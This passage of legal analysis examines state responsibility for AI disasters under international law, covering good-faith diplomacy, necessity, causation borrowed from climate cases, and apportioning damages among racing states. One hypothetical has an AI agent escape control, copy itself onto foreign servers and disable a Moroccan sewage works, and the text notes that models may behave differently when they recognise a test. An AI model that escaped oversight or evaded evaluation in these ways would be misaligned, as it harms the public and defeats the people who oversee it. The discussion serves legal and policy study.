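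Finally, governments might have to give notice of major steps. Due diligence already includes a duty to notify and consult, which extends to information that states need for meaningful co-operation. A plan to let AI systems carry out most of the research on their successors is an obvious candidate for notice, since it could suddenly speed up the race. Governments will resist, because rivals would learn from an announcement what to copy. A confidential warning that describes the kind of capability involved, but not the technical method, would be a sensible compromise.

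#### How to recognise good faith

In 1957 an arbitral tribunal considered a French plan to divert water from Lake Lanoux, which fed a river flowing into Spain. It held that France did not need Spain's consent, but did have to negotiate in good faith. Its examples of bad faith included breaking off talks without justification, delaying them abnormally, ignoring agreed procedures and systematically refusing to consider the other side's proposals or interests. In a 1969 dispute over the North Sea continental shelf, the ICJ added that negotiations are not meaningful if a state insists on its own position without considering any change to it.

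These tests suit AI because they concern conduct. A government may reject a weak agreement, or insist on inspections that its rival dislikes, and still be acting in good faith. It is probably acting in bad faith if it demands inspections of foreign laboratories while refusing any at home, or agrees to an incident hotline and never appoints anyone to answer it. Repeatedly sending officials who have no authority to discuss safety would also suggest bad faith.

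### The diplomatic record to December 2026

#### The United States and China

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington on 25 September 2026. The two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026), quoting Reuters, reports that they also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round set for November. The White House said the leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

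The significance of this is open to dispute. In *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, Mills (2026) reports that the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, spoke of "no specific new AI developments". Trump said he would leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

The messages in November were just as mixed. Euronews published *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), and a day later News Made Clear published *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026). The two positions are compatible, since a president can oppose a global regulator and still want to agree on rules with one rival.

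On this record, it would be hard to show that either government has refused to co-operate. The Court said in the climate opinion that states may choose how to co-operate, provided they act in good faith and with due diligence. They may choose direct talks, and rejecting global regulation is not in itself bad faith, because no state has to conclude a treaty.

The claimant's case would be stronger if the promises produced no results. A court would examine whether the November round took place, what each side proposed, and whether anyone has ever used the incident channel to send a warning. It should apply the same test to China, because calling for co-operation is easy. If Chinese officials publicly favoured safety rules but withheld news of a dangerous incident, they too would be failing to co-operate.

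#### The UN dialogue

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session in Geneva in July 2026, drawing on the UN scientific panel's first report. The next session is due in New York in 2027. The dialogue gives states without leading AI firms a chance to be heard, which matters because a disaster could harm them too. But it was designed for discussion rather than for negotiating binding limits, and its remit, like the panel's, excludes military AI.

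Attendance alone is therefore weak evidence of good faith. The United States told the Security Council in September 2025 that it rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies. That is a legitimate objection to one method of governing AI, and it would be evidence of bad faith only if American officials also refused to discuss the dangers through any other channel.

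#### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain has made the most ambitious of these proposals. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants the G20 group of major economies, which includes the United States and China, to reach a deal during Britain's presidency in 2027. The proposed Manchester Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (EconoTimes, 2026).

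This covers much of what a duty to co-operate could require, and a proposal with a deadline is good evidence of Britain's own good faith. Britain's AI Security Institute has also given a reason for urgency, saying that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

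Getting the two main AI powers to accept it is harder. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of a Politico story, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies among the obstacles, and also mentions internal disagreements and a very tight timetable. G20 declarations are not normally binding, and leaders usually adopt them by consensus, so the text may become vague enough for everyone to accept.

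The negotiations could still produce evidence for a later case. A government that proposed amendments to make independent checks workable would have a good answer to a charge of bad faith. If a government removed every specific commitment and offered nothing in return, a claimant could compare the drafts to show what that government had refused to do.

### Necessity and a rival's breach

A government might admit that it broke its duty but plead necessity, claiming that it had no choice. Article 25 of the ILC Articles requires that the conduct be the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and that it not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the duty is owed or of the international community. A state that contributed to the situation cannot plead necessity.

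Hungary failed this test in 1997, after abandoning a dam project agreed with Czechoslovakia. It cited ecological dangers, but the ICJ found that they were not imminent, that Hungary had other ways of dealing with them, and that it had helped to cause the situation. A racing government would face similar difficulties. It could have negotiated or required better tests, and its own policies probably helped to start the race. Its conduct would also endanger other states, which have an essential interest in avoiding an AI disaster.

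A government might argue instead that it could stop performing its duty to prevent harm because its rival had stopped first. This reasoning can work for promises that two states make only to each other, such as an agreement to exchange prisoners. But the duty to prevent harm also protects other countries, so a breach by China would not end the protection owed to Kenya.

A state may sometimes take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts intended to make a wrongdoer comply. Countermeasures must be proportionate and directed at the wrongdoer, and they may not affect obligations to protect fundamental human rights. The United States could perhaps respond to a Chinese breach by suspending a trade commitment to China, but letting American firms skip safety tests would pressure China only by increasing the danger to everyone.

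## Proving that a breach caused damage

A breach alone makes a state responsible, but an injured state that wants reparation must show that the breach caused its loss. A government that failed to require safety tests is therefore still responsible even if it proves that the tests would have made no difference, though it may not have to pay compensation.

### What the ICJ requires

Some governments argued in the climate case that the causes of climate change are too diffuse for anyone to prove causation, and others argued that the Court should presume it. The Court rejected both arguments (paragraph 435 of the text that the UN General Assembly circulated). A state may owe reparation even if its breach was only one of several causes, but the claimant must still prove the link between the breach and the damage.

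The test is whether there is "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and the injury. *Causation Puzzles in International Climate Litigation* (Nollkaemper, 2024) treats this as a test of legal causation, which keeps states from being responsible for every remote consequence of their conduct. It is separate from the factual "but for" test of whether the harm would have happened without the breach. In paragraph 436, the ICJ called its test flexible because the required link can vary with the rule broken and the type of injury. The court did not explain how much weaker the link may be in a climate case.

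In paragraph 437, the Court divides the proof into two stages. A claimant must first connect an event or trend, such as a drought, to human-caused climate change, which scientists can often do. The claimant must then show to what extent a particular state or group of states caused the damage, a question the Court left to individual cases.

By analogy, a claimant in an AI case would first have to show that an AI system caused the damage, and then connect the damage to a government's breach.

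### What climate science can prove

For the first stage, scientists compare the actual world with a simulated one that has no human influence on the climate. *On the importance of tail assumptions in climate extreme event attribution* (2025) explains how two probabilities can express different kinds of causation. Call the chance of an extreme event *p*₁ in the actual climate and *p*₀ in the simulated one. Under some simplifying assumptions, the probability that the event would not have happened without human influence is

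1 − *p*₀/*p*₁.

If warming raised the yearly chance of a severe heatwave from 2 to 6 percent, there is a 67 percent chance that a heatwave that occurred would not have happened without warming, although warming was far from enough to cause it by itself. Because extreme events are rare, estimates like these depend on assumptions about how quickly the probability falls as events become more extreme.

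Scientists can extend the comparison from weather to its effects on people. *Attributing excess conflict risk in Syria to anthropogenic climate change* (2025) compares the risk of conflict after the drought that preceded Syria's civil war with the risk after the milder drought that would have occurred without human-caused climate change. It estimates that climate change raised the risk by 1.1 to 7.3 percent, with 90 percent confidence. This is strong evidence that climate change had some effect, but it doesn't justify blaming the whole war on climate change, let alone on one country's emissions.

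Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin addressed the second stage in a 2025 article in *Nature*, which linked losses from extreme heat to individual fossil fuel companies. They ran a climate model with all emissions and again without one company's. They used the difference in global temperature to estimate changes in each region's hottest days, then used past data on heat and economic growth to estimate the lost income. Emissions linked to Chevron, including those from customers burning its fuel, very likely cost the world between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion from 1991 to 2020.

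Governments still dispute such methods in court. New York passed a law to make fossil fuel companies pay towards the costs of climate change, and the federal government sued to stop it. *Expert Declaration of Justin S. Mankin* (2025), filed in New York's defence, explains how scientists trace emissions to companies and then to harm. As Mankin understands it, the United States objects that New York is seeking money without any certainty that the companies' emissions caused harm in the state.

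Even the basic science is politically contested in America. In January 2026, a group of state attorneys general complained that a climate chapter written for judges gave conclusive opinions on seriously disputed matters. A response from its authors, published by Columbia Law School (2026), defended the chapter.

### Why a loss from emissions is not yet a loss from a breach

Callahan and Mankin compare the actual world with one in which a company emitted nothing. A court needs to compare it with a world in which the state obeyed the law, and a law-abiding state would still have emitted something. In *On the Science-Coloured Glasses of the ICJ* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025), the legal scholar Katalin Sulyok distinguishes harmful emissions from wrongful ones. Every tonne is harmful because it warms the planet, but only tonnes that result from a breach are wrongful.

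The difference can be very large. About 42 percent of humanity's emissions have occurred since 1990. Suppose one state's emissions followed the same pattern, and the law required it to emit a tenth less from 1990 on. Its wrongful emissions would be about 4 percent of its total. If a study found that all its emissions had cost another country $100 billion, the claim for breach would be closer to $4 billion. Scientists would have to rerun the model for a better figure, because damage does not rise in exact proportion to emissions. They could not say when the duty began or how large a cut it required, because those are legal questions.

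#### Whether the Court made causation look too easy

The 42 percent figure comes from Judge Georg Nolte's declaration, attached to the ICJ opinion. According to Sulyok, he defended the Court's definition of a wrongful act and stressed that "only a limited amount" of emissions since industrialisation came from such acts. This makes large compensation claims harder. Nolte warned about how people might read the opinion, but he did not complain that the Court made causation look easy. Columbia Law School's *What the Court Didn't Say* (2025) quotes him as saying that states might avoid new treaty obligations that could expose them to "unpredictable legal consequences".

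Judge Abdulqawi Yusuf called the Court's account of wrongful acts "completely detached from empirical realities". In Sulyok's reading, he wanted each state's responsibility to be proportional to its cumulative emissions since 1850. That would make the second stage much easier, because a claimant could use emissions records directly. It would also hold states responsible for emissions that broke no rule at the time.

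Foster comes closest to saying that readers have overestimated the opinion. She finds that the Court's evidence establishes causation only at a general level, for increases in heatwaves, floods and drought, and suggests that expectations should be "calibrated down". A prudent claimant might expect a declaration that the state broke the law, or an approximate lump sum. Sulyok is more optimistic. She argues that robust evidence can already establish causality, and that the real conflict is between an old legal outlook of "climate impunity" and a new one of accountability. But she agrees that a claimant must still prove legal causation separately. Foster's reading is the safer guide for anyone seeking compensation, because the Court never applied its test to an actual loss.

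### When the breach is a failure to act

A government that fails to regulate AI usually breaches its duty by omission. The claimant then has to prove what would have happened if the government had acted.

The Bosnia case shows how hard it can be to prove that a breach caused damage. The ICJ found that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the Srebrenica genocide, even though Serbia's best efforts might have failed. But to receive compensation, Bosnia had to show with a sufficient degree of certainty that the genocide "would in fact have been averted" if Serbia had complied (para. 462). Nobody had proved that Serbia's influence over the Bosnian Serb forces would have been enough, so the Court awarded no compensation and treated its declaration that Serbia had broken the law as a sufficient remedy.

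By the same reasoning, a government found in breach in an AI case could raise the futility defence again. It could argue that criminals would have used a foreign model anyway, and this time the claimant would have to disprove it.

The rule is especially harsh when more countries did wrong than were needed to cause the disaster. In the earlier example, engineers can repair twenty software flaws a month. Suppose that models from each of four countries let attackers find ten, for a total of forty. If any one country had prevented its ten, thirty would have remained, still too many to repair. Under the "but for" test, no country caused the resulting toxic leaks.

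Tort lawyers have developed a more lenient test for such cases, under which an act counts as a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. Any three of the four countries would have been enough to overwhelm the engineers, and each was a necessary member of such a group, so all four count as causes. This is a better answer than saying that none of them caused the leaks, but the ICJ has not adopted the test.

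Under another approach, which Nollkaemper calls "contribution as causation", courts rely on a state's contribution to climate change, general scientific evidence and the state's duty to act. They do not require proof that the state caused a particular harm. The "real prospect" test that the European Court of Human Rights applied to Switzerland is similarly lenient. Nollkaemper finds that contribution as causation has so far helped courts establish responsibility more than award compensation. For claims about damage, he suggests that a state responsible for a substantial part of a significant harm has itself caused significant harm. No court had relied on this argument when he wrote in 2024, but it could matter because the ten largest emitters, counting the EU as one, produce over two-thirds of global emissions.

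National courts have disagreed about whether an emitter can be liable for a small contribution to climate change. A German court in Essen rejected a Peruvian farmer's claim against the energy company RWE because no single emitter substantially increased the effects of climate change. In 2025 an appeal court in Hamm accepted that a large emitter could in principle be liable, but dismissed the claim because the danger to the farmer's house was too small.

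The ICJ has also relaxed its approach once in a case about omissions. In 2022 it required Uganda, which had occupied a region of Congo, to prove that its failures had not caused particular injuries there. An occupying army has far more control over events than a government has over foreign criminals who use its firms' models, so a claimant in an AI case should not rely on the same treatment.

### Three AI cases

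#### An attack traced to one model

Suppose a gang uses an American company's model to break into the control system of a Chilean copper mine, and acid floods a river. The company's usage logs contain the commands the model wrote, and the mine's network records show the same commands arriving seconds later. Together, these records nearly complete the first stage of proving causation.

Chile must still show that an American breach caused the flood. Suppose it has shown that due diligence required a rule that developers block attacks on industrial equipment. Experts could build a copy of the mine's network and repeat the attack with and without this safeguard. If the attack worked in eight of ten attempts without it and in one of ten with it, the climate formula would give an 88 percent chance that the safeguard would have prevented the flood. But if the gang could have switched to another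 country's model that worked in seven of ten attempts, the figure would fall to about 13 percent.

The experts would need the exact version of the model, its safety settings and earlier evaluations of its hacking ability. Companies replace models often, so Chile should ask the American government to preserve all three immediately. Chile should also ask for reports of earlier incidents, which might show that officials had time to impose the safeguard.

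The United States might argue that the gang's crime broke the causal chain. Nuno Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, argues that when a state deploys AI for cyber operations, only highly sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation might excuse the state. His argument concerns a state's own systems, but it also fits a duty to regulate companies. If the missing rule was meant to stop criminals, the gang's involvement is a poor reason to ignore the United States' failure to make it.

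If the hackers may have worked for a government, Chile would need different evidence. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) separates whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment, because proof of one does not prove another. The key record for proving deployment is the authorisation that names the unit or commander who activated the system, and such records are rarely public. The paper concludes that the public evidence is not enough to establish command responsibility for Chinese cyber operations, although an American advisory identifies the actor.

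#### A downloadable model from several countries

Suppose a Chinese company publishes a model's weights. An Indian company retrains the model to find software flaws, and a Canadian hobbyist removes its safeguards. Someone then uses the resulting model on a private computer to open the gates of a dam in Peru.

No company has usage logs, because the model ran on the attacker's own machine. If police seize the computer, experts can compare the model's weights with those of published models, since a retrained model's weights usually stay close to the original's. Without the weights, Peru may be unable to prove which model the attacker used.

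After identifying the model, experts would still need to determine which contributions mattered. They could test all three versions on a copy of the dam's control system. If the Chinese original always failed, the Indian version was capable of the attack but refused, and the Canadian version carried it out, then all three contributions were necessary to this attack. The claim would be much weaker if dozens of other downloadable models could also have carried it out.

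Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives a similar example: a Southeast Asian company builds a medical chatbot on an American open model, and the chatbot gives people false health information. The company is the clearer target for a legal claim, while the foreign developer's legal position is unsettled.

Peru would therefore need the Indian company's training logs, the version history from the site that hosted the files, and any tests the Chinese company ran with the safeguards removed. It would also have to prove what each government should have done and what difference that would have made. A Chinese rule requiring testing would not have helped if the company could publish a dangerous model anyway. Canada could probably have done little about an unknown hobbyist, so Peru's claim against Canada may fail before causation becomes an issue.

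#### A loss of control after shortened tests

Suppose an American company plans twelve weeks of safety tests but stops after four because a Chinese rival has announced a launch. The American company's AI agent later escapes control, copies itself onto foreign servers and disables a sewage works in Morocco, polluting the coast. Investigators may be able to prove from the company's logs that its agent did the damage, but proving that the damage happened because the tests were cut short is much harder.

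Morocco's claim against the United States depends on several predictions. Suppose there was a 90 percent chance that the company would have obeyed a rule requiring the full twelve weeks, a 60 percent chance that the extra tests would then have revealed the fault, and an 80 percent chance that the company would then have fixed it. Together, these give only a 43 percent chance of avoiding the accident. A claim against China needs another step, because Morocco must show that a Chinese breach led to the rushed launch and so to the American company's decision. If proper Chinese rules had a 50 percent chance of preventing the rush, the chance of avoiding the accident would be 24 percent, even if the American company was certain to complete its tests without the rush.

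These numbers are invented, but they show that a causal chain can be less likely than not even when there is a good argument for each step. This is why competitive pressure is easier to use as evidence of risk than as a basis for compensation.

The original testing plan and dated messages between managers would show why the tests stopped. Training logs might show when the dangerous behaviour first appeared, and evaluation results would show what the company knew at launch. The most useful evidence would be a saved copy of the model, because experts could run the eight weeks of tests that the company skipped. They should follow the original plan without knowing how the accident happened, since anyone who knows the fault will find it more easily. A model can behave differently when it recognises a test, so if the experts found nothing, that would not prove that the original tests would have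 missed the problem.

### Getting the evidence

AI companies and their governments hold most of these records. Tran discusses proposals to help victims by presuming that an AI system was defective unless its developer proves otherwise. A claimant could not simply rely on such a presumption before the ICJ, because the Court refused to presume causation in the climate opinion.

A claimant state could rely on the Corfu Channel case. In 1949 the International Court of Justice accepted that a victim often cannot get direct proof of what happened inside another state's territory, and allowed "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact". If a government let a company delete its test results after a disaster, the claimant could ask the Court to infer that the results would have supported its case. However, the inference must leave no room for reasonable doubt, and missing results would not by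 themselves prove that better tests would have prevented the disaster. The Court can ask a government for documents and formally note a refusal, but it cannot search a company's offices.

A future AI treaty could simplify the dispute by making breaches easier to prove. *From Particles to Policy* (2026) proposes a way to do this for solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. A state that blamed another for a drought would first have to show from measurements that the other state had exceeded its agreed limit, and tagged particles would identify who had released them. An AI treaty could similarly require companies to save models and test results for inspectors. Inspectors could then establish a breach without arguing about the disaster that followed, although a state that wanted compensation would still have to prove that the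 missing tests would have made a difference.

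## Dividing responsibility among several states

Suppose a claimant proves that careless regulation in two countries helped cause an AI disaster, and that the causal link is close enough for compensation. The court must then decide how much each government owes. The ICJ addressed this question, known as apportionment, in paragraphs 429 to 432 of the climate opinion.

### What the ICJ said about shares

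Some governments had argued that it was hard to hold any one state responsible for climate change because many states cause the harm over a long period and many suffer it. The Court replied that scientists can determine each state's current and historical contribution to global emissions. It pointed to the emissions reports that states must submit under the UN climate convention and to studies that trace historical emissions to individual states. Tigre, Martini and colleagues consider this finding one of the opinion's strong foundations for state responsibility.

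The same paragraph limits responsibility to breaches of an obligation, so emitting greenhouse gases is not in itself wrongful. A country's share of emissions therefore includes emissions that broke no rule. The Court did not say that a state with 12 percent of the world's emissions owes 12 percent of the compensation, and it gave no other formula.

The Court acknowledged that having many contributors can make it harder to determine how far one state's breach caused the harm, but held that the existing rules can deal with several wrongdoers and several victims. Each injured state may separately invoke the responsibility of every state whose wrongful act damaged the climate system. In each case, courts must settle the facts needed to divide responsibility.

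Most of this should apply to AI too, because the rules on several wrongdoers are part of the general law of state responsibility and do not depend on the kind of harm. The finding about measurement would not apply, because there is no common unit in which to measure AI risk.

### Why the Court gave no formula

The Court said the General Assembly had not asked it to identify the states that owe reparation or to calculate amounts, and that the consequences of a breach depend on the particular breach and harm. It also declined to say when the relevant duties began or when states first broke them. Some participants wanted to treat emissions over many years as one continuing or composite breach, but the Court thought this would require studying each state's conduct.

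According to Verfassungsblog's *Looking for an African Perspective on the ICJ’s Climate Advisory Opinion* (2025), Judge Abdulqawi Yusuf called the opinion a "learned scholarly dissertation" and accused the Court of rephrasing the Assembly's question to avoid ruling on the largest emitters. He thought that describing climate change as the result of all states' activities played down the historic responsibility of a few. He also wanted the Court to consider international liability for harm from lawful activities, which might let victims recover compensation without proving a breach.

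Judge Julia Sebutinde objected for almost the opposite reason. She thought the Court should have left attribution and causation to disputes between particular states, and should have said more about climate justice.

Papadaki (2026), in *In a general manner*, finds some support for Yusuf in the wording and origins of the question, which singled out small island states. But she argues that the opinion's generality has made it useful, because the International Law Commission could quickly draw on it in several projects.

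The Court had good reasons not to calculate shares for states whose conduct it had not examined. Those reasons do not explain why it also left open when a victim of several wrongdoers may recover its full losses from one of them. That question is purely legal, and the Court could have said more about it without naming a state.

The UN's member states have been just as reluctant to assign shares of responsibility. When the General Assembly endorsed the opinion in May 2026, it asked the Secretary-General for a report on compliance that did not imply anyone was responsible. Climate Rights International (2026), a campaign group, complained that this prevents the Secretary-General from saying "who is responsible or who should pay".

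### One wrongful act or several

Article 47 of the ILC Articles applies when several states are responsible for the same wrongful act. The injured state may hold each of them responsible for that act, but it may not recover more in total than it lost. The International Law Commission's (2007) commentary gives examples of such shared responsibility. Two states may carry out an operation together, they may act through a common body such as a joint authority for a boundary river, or one may direct and control the other.

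States can also cause a single injury through separate wrongful acts. The Commission's example is a river that several states pollute through separate discharges. Article 47 does not cover this situation, so a court judges each state by its own conduct and its own obligations.

An AI race normally resembles the polluted river. If the American government fails to regulate American firms and the Chinese government fails to regulate Chinese ones, each commits a separate omission. Article 47 would apply if two allied governments ran a joint laboratory that released a dangerous model, because both would be responsible for the release.

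A claimant probably could not hold each state responsible for the whole race by calling it one joint act. Rival governments respond to each other, but they are competing, not carrying out a common operation.

The claimant also has to know whether the injury is divisible. In the earlier example, criminals use models from six countries to attack sewage works around a shared sea. If usage logs show which country's model was used against each plant, that country alone is responsible for the cost of repairing it. The loss of the fishery is harder to divide, because the sewage mixed in the water and no one can tell which plant's sewage killed which fish. Lawyers call such an injury indivisible. If several countries' carelessness made a loss of control more likely, the resulting injury would usually be indivisible too.

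### Whether one state can owe the whole amount

Many national legal systems apply joint and several liability to indivisible injuries, so the victim may recover the whole loss from any one wrongdoer, who may then seek shares from the others. The Commission warned against assuming that international law works the same way. It said that Article 47 "neither recognizes a general rule of joint and several responsibility" nor rules out that several states can be responsible for the same act.

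The International Law Commission's commentary on compensation is more helpful to a victim. When a state's breach combines with another cause to produce an injury, international tribunals have generally not reduced the compensation unless the victim was partly at fault. In the Corfu Channel case, Yugoslavia appears to have laid the mines, while Albania only failed to warn the British ships. The International Court of Justice still awarded Britain the full amount of its claim against Albania. According to the Commission, a state can avoid paying for part of an injury only if that part is causally separate from the harm its own breach caused.

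One arbitral tribunal went further in the *Zafiro* case, which concerned looting by the crew of an American naval supply ship in the Philippines. Others had clearly done some of the looting, but nobody could tell how much. The tribunal held the United States liable for the whole loss, and took account of the other looters only by refusing to add interest. A claimant in an AI case could cite this decision if two governments had both been careless and neither could show how much of the damage the other had caused.

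Nauru sued Australia at the ICJ over damage from phosphate mining on the island, which Australia had administered on behalf of itself, Britain and New Zealand. The Court expressly left open whether Australia would owe the whole amount or only a part. Australia then settled for a sum equal to Nauru's full claim, and the other two governments later agreed to contribute. The settlement shows how one state can pay in full and the others can contribute afterward, but it does not establish a rule.

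A treaty can set out in advance how states divide responsibility. Under the 1972 convention on damage from space objects, if two states' satellites collide and cause damage to a third state, the injured state may recover full compensation from either of them. The two launching states divide the cost according to how far each was at fault. If nobody can establish how far each was at fault, they pay equal shares. An AI treaty could copy this arrangement, but a court could not simply apply it to AI without such a treaty.

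#### The 2020 Guiding Principles

*Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (Nollkaemper, d’Aspremont and colleagues, 2020) proposes, as a general rule, that if the wrongful acts of several states contribute to one indivisible injury, each state owes full reparation unless its contribution was negligible. Under this proposal, a state that has paid in full may recover from the others.

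The rule would help a claimant in an AI case because it covers separate wrongful acts as well as a single shared one, so the claimant would not have to show that the racing states acted together. The principles would also help by covering contributions that are "individual, concurrent or cumulative", although each contribution must still have a causal relationship with the injury.

The principles include a separate rule for states that act in concert, but it applies only when they take part in a course of conduct to achieve agreed goals. It would therefore fit allies with a joint AI programme better than rivals. Another rule requires each responsible state to ensure that the others end any continuing breach and, where circumstances require, give assurances that they will not repeat it. Rivals could hardly comply, since neither the United States nor China can make the other regulate its AI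 firms.

The principles are a scholarly proposal, and no court has to follow them. A committee of six international lawyers drafted them between 2016 and 2019, after a research project at the University of Amsterdam, and consulted practitioners and international judges. The committee describes the principles as interpretations of existing rules but does not separate statements of current law from suggestions for developing it. It also says that the International Law Commission's work "has little to offer" on shared responsibility. A defendant would quote that remark to argue that the proposed rule is new.

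### What the ICJ did in Congo's case against Uganda

In the International Court of Justice's *Armed Activities* (2022), Congo sought compensation from Uganda for a war in which other states and many rebel groups had also fought. For some of the damage that others had helped cause, Congo asked Uganda to pay 45 percent, a figure meant to match the proportion of Congolese territory under Ugandan influence. The Court said the calculation had "no basis in law or in fact", but it held that Uganda could not escape payment merely because the damage had several causes.

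A country's share of the world's AI chips measures what it controls, much like Uganda's share of territory. A claimant who wants to use computing power to divide responsibility for an AI disaster would have to show how the country's share of chips relates to the breach and the damage.

In paragraph 98, the Court said that when several actors are responsible for an injury, one of them must sometimes make full reparation, and it cited Corfu Channel. In other situations, it said, courts should instead allocate responsibility for part of the injury among the actors. The Court did not give a test for choosing between the two.

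The climate opinion quotes this paragraph but joins the beginning of the sentence about full reparation to the end of the sentence about allocation, omitting the words about one actor making full reparation. A defendant could argue that the Court has now chosen allocation for dangers that many states create together.

The claimant has a good answer, because neither passage that the 2022 judgment relied on for allocation supports reducing a victim's compensation for an indivisible injury. Both passages come from the Commission's commentary. One concerns injuries with causally separate parts, and the other concerns the space treaty, which lets the victim recover full compensation before the wrongdoers divide the cost. The climate opinion also did not expressly reject the words it left out. Still, a court could quote the climate opinion to support limiting a state's liability to its own share.

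#### The award

The Court ordered Uganda to pay $325 million in five yearly instalments of $65 million, according to Ventura's *Introductory Note to Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo*. The Panafrican News Agency reported that the total consisted of $225 million for harm to people, $40 million for property and $60 million for natural resources. Congo had asked for more than $11 billion, so it was awarded less than 3 percent of its claim.

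The Court reached these amounts by awarding global sums, which are single figures that the judges choose, with fairness in mind, from the range the evidence allows. The Court said it may exceptionally award a global sum when a wrongful act has certainly caused a real injury but the evidence does not permit a precise valuation. It did not state what percentage of the war's total damage it assigned to Uganda.

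After an AI disaster, a global sum could help a claimant who can prove the damage but not its exact amount. But the claimant might receive far less than the full loss and might never learn how the judges had allowed for the other wrongdoers. The claimant would also still have to prove that the breach caused the injury.

#### The International Law Commission's work on compensation

The International Law Commission may eventually produce more detailed rules. Its special rapporteur on compensation, Mārtiņš Paparinskis, submitted a first report (A/CN.4/793) in March 2026. The Commission's *Compensation for the damage caused by internationally wrongful acts* (2026) lists the topic as work in progress.

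Papadaki quotes Paparinskis on the climate opinion and situations with many injured and responsible actors. He finds that the Court "appeared to suggest" that global sums and considerations of fairness were particularly appropriate for climate change. Papadaki calls this conclusion careful and tentative, but it may still go slightly beyond the opinion, which said that courts may award a global sum "on an exceptional basis". The quoted passage also does not explain how to divide such a sum among several states.

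*Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Compensation* (2026) argues that the rules should vary with the obligation a state has broken. Oyarzábal wants the Commission to treat concurrent causes as one of the general limits on compensation. He also supports Paparinskis's proposal for a safeguard against crippling awards.

That safeguard could matter a great deal in AI cases. If a small state hosted one careless developer, joint and several liability could leave it owing the whole cost of a global disaster. Uganda argued in the Congo case that a state should not have to pay more than it can afford. The ICJ found that Uganda could afford the award, so it did not have to decide whether such a limit exists.

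### A hypothetical example

In a hypothetical example, states A, B and C have 60, 30 and 10 percent of the world's frontier computing power. An AI disaster does $100 billion of damage in state D. A and B had failed to require reasonable safety tests, while C had met its obligations.

If the court divides the cost in proportion to computing power, A owes $60 billion and B owes $30 billion. C has done nothing wrong, so D cannot recover the remaining $10 billion. This result is odd because C's computing power reduces what A and B owe without reducing D's loss. If C had half the world's computing power, D would recover only half its loss. The court could solve this by counting only the wrongdoers' computing power, in which case A would owe about $67 billion and B about $33 billion.

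If the law made states liable for harm from lawful activities, as Judge Yusuf suggested, C might owe its $10 billion even though it had broken no rule.

The court could also divide the cost equally, so that A and B owe $50 billion each. Under joint and several liability, D may claim the whole $100 billion from either of them, and the one that pays may seek a contribution from the other.

The choice between fixed shares and joint and several liability determines who bears the loss if a wrongdoer does not pay. If B refuses to pay, D goes without B's part under fixed shares, whereas under joint and several liability A must cover it and then try to recover the money from B. The difference matters because D may not be able to bring both states before a court.

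#### When two states are more dangerous together

Dividing the cost by computing power assumes that a state with twice the computing power adds twice the risk. In a race, the risk may depend much more on how the states affect each other. In the next calculation, a state "races" if it lets its firms develop AI without the care the law requires.

| Who races | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 2% |
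| Only A | 6% |
| Only B | 4% |
| Both A and B | 20% |

Suppose both states raced and the disaster happened. If A alone had taken proper care, the risk would have been 4 percent instead of 20, a reduction of 16 percentage points. If B alone had done so, it would have been 6 percent, a reduction of 14 points. These reductions add up to 30 points, although racing by both states added only 18.

Twelve points of risk exist only when both states race. Either state could have removed them by taking proper care, so the calculation counts them twice.

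Under the formula from climate science, there is an 80 percent chance that the disaster would not have happened if A had taken proper care, and a 70 percent chance for B. Each state may therefore have caused the whole disaster. The double counting is a problem only when a court wants shares that add up to 100 percent, not when it decides whether each state caused the disaster.

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a method for dividing the gains when people co-operate, and it can also be used to divide a loss. A court would imagine the states starting to race one at a time and record how much risk each one adds. It would repeat this for every possible order and take the average for each state.

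| Order | Risk A adds | Risk B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A starts, then B | 4 points | 14 points |
| B starts, then A | 16 points | 2 points |
| Average | 10 points | 8 points |

The averages sum to the 18 points that racing added. The other 2 points are the background risk that would have existed if both states had obeyed the law. Dividing the $100 billion loss in the same proportions makes A's share $50 billion and B's $40 billion, with $10 billion for background risk.

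If the court divides the loss strictly by risk, D bears the last $10 billion. But once courts find that a breach caused damage, they usually award compensation for all of it. A court that took this approach could award D the full $100 billion and use the averages only to divide it between the wrongdoers. A would then pay about $56 billion and B about $44 billion.

| Rule | A owes | B owes | D does not recover |
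|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all computing power | $60 billion | $30 billion | $10 billion |
| Equal shares | $50 billion | $50 billion | Nothing |
| Joint and several liability | Up to $100 billion | Up to $100 billion | Nothing, if either state can pay |
| Average added risk | $50 billion | $40 billion | $10 billion |

#### Objections to the average

The Shapley method involves a choice about fairness, even though it looks neutral, because it divides the 12 points of shared risk equally, giving each state 6. A court could instead divide them in proportion to the risk each state adds by racing alone, which is 4 points for A and 2 for B. A would then be responsible for a total of 12 points, or $60 billion, and B for 6 points, or $30 billion.

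The method also does not account for the order of events. Suppose A raced first and B followed. A court could blame B for 14 points, because B turned a moderate danger into a serious one. It could also blame A for some of those points if A's conduct provoked B. Evidence about who raced first should therefore affect the division. But B could not shift all the blame to A, because A's breach did not release B from its own duty.

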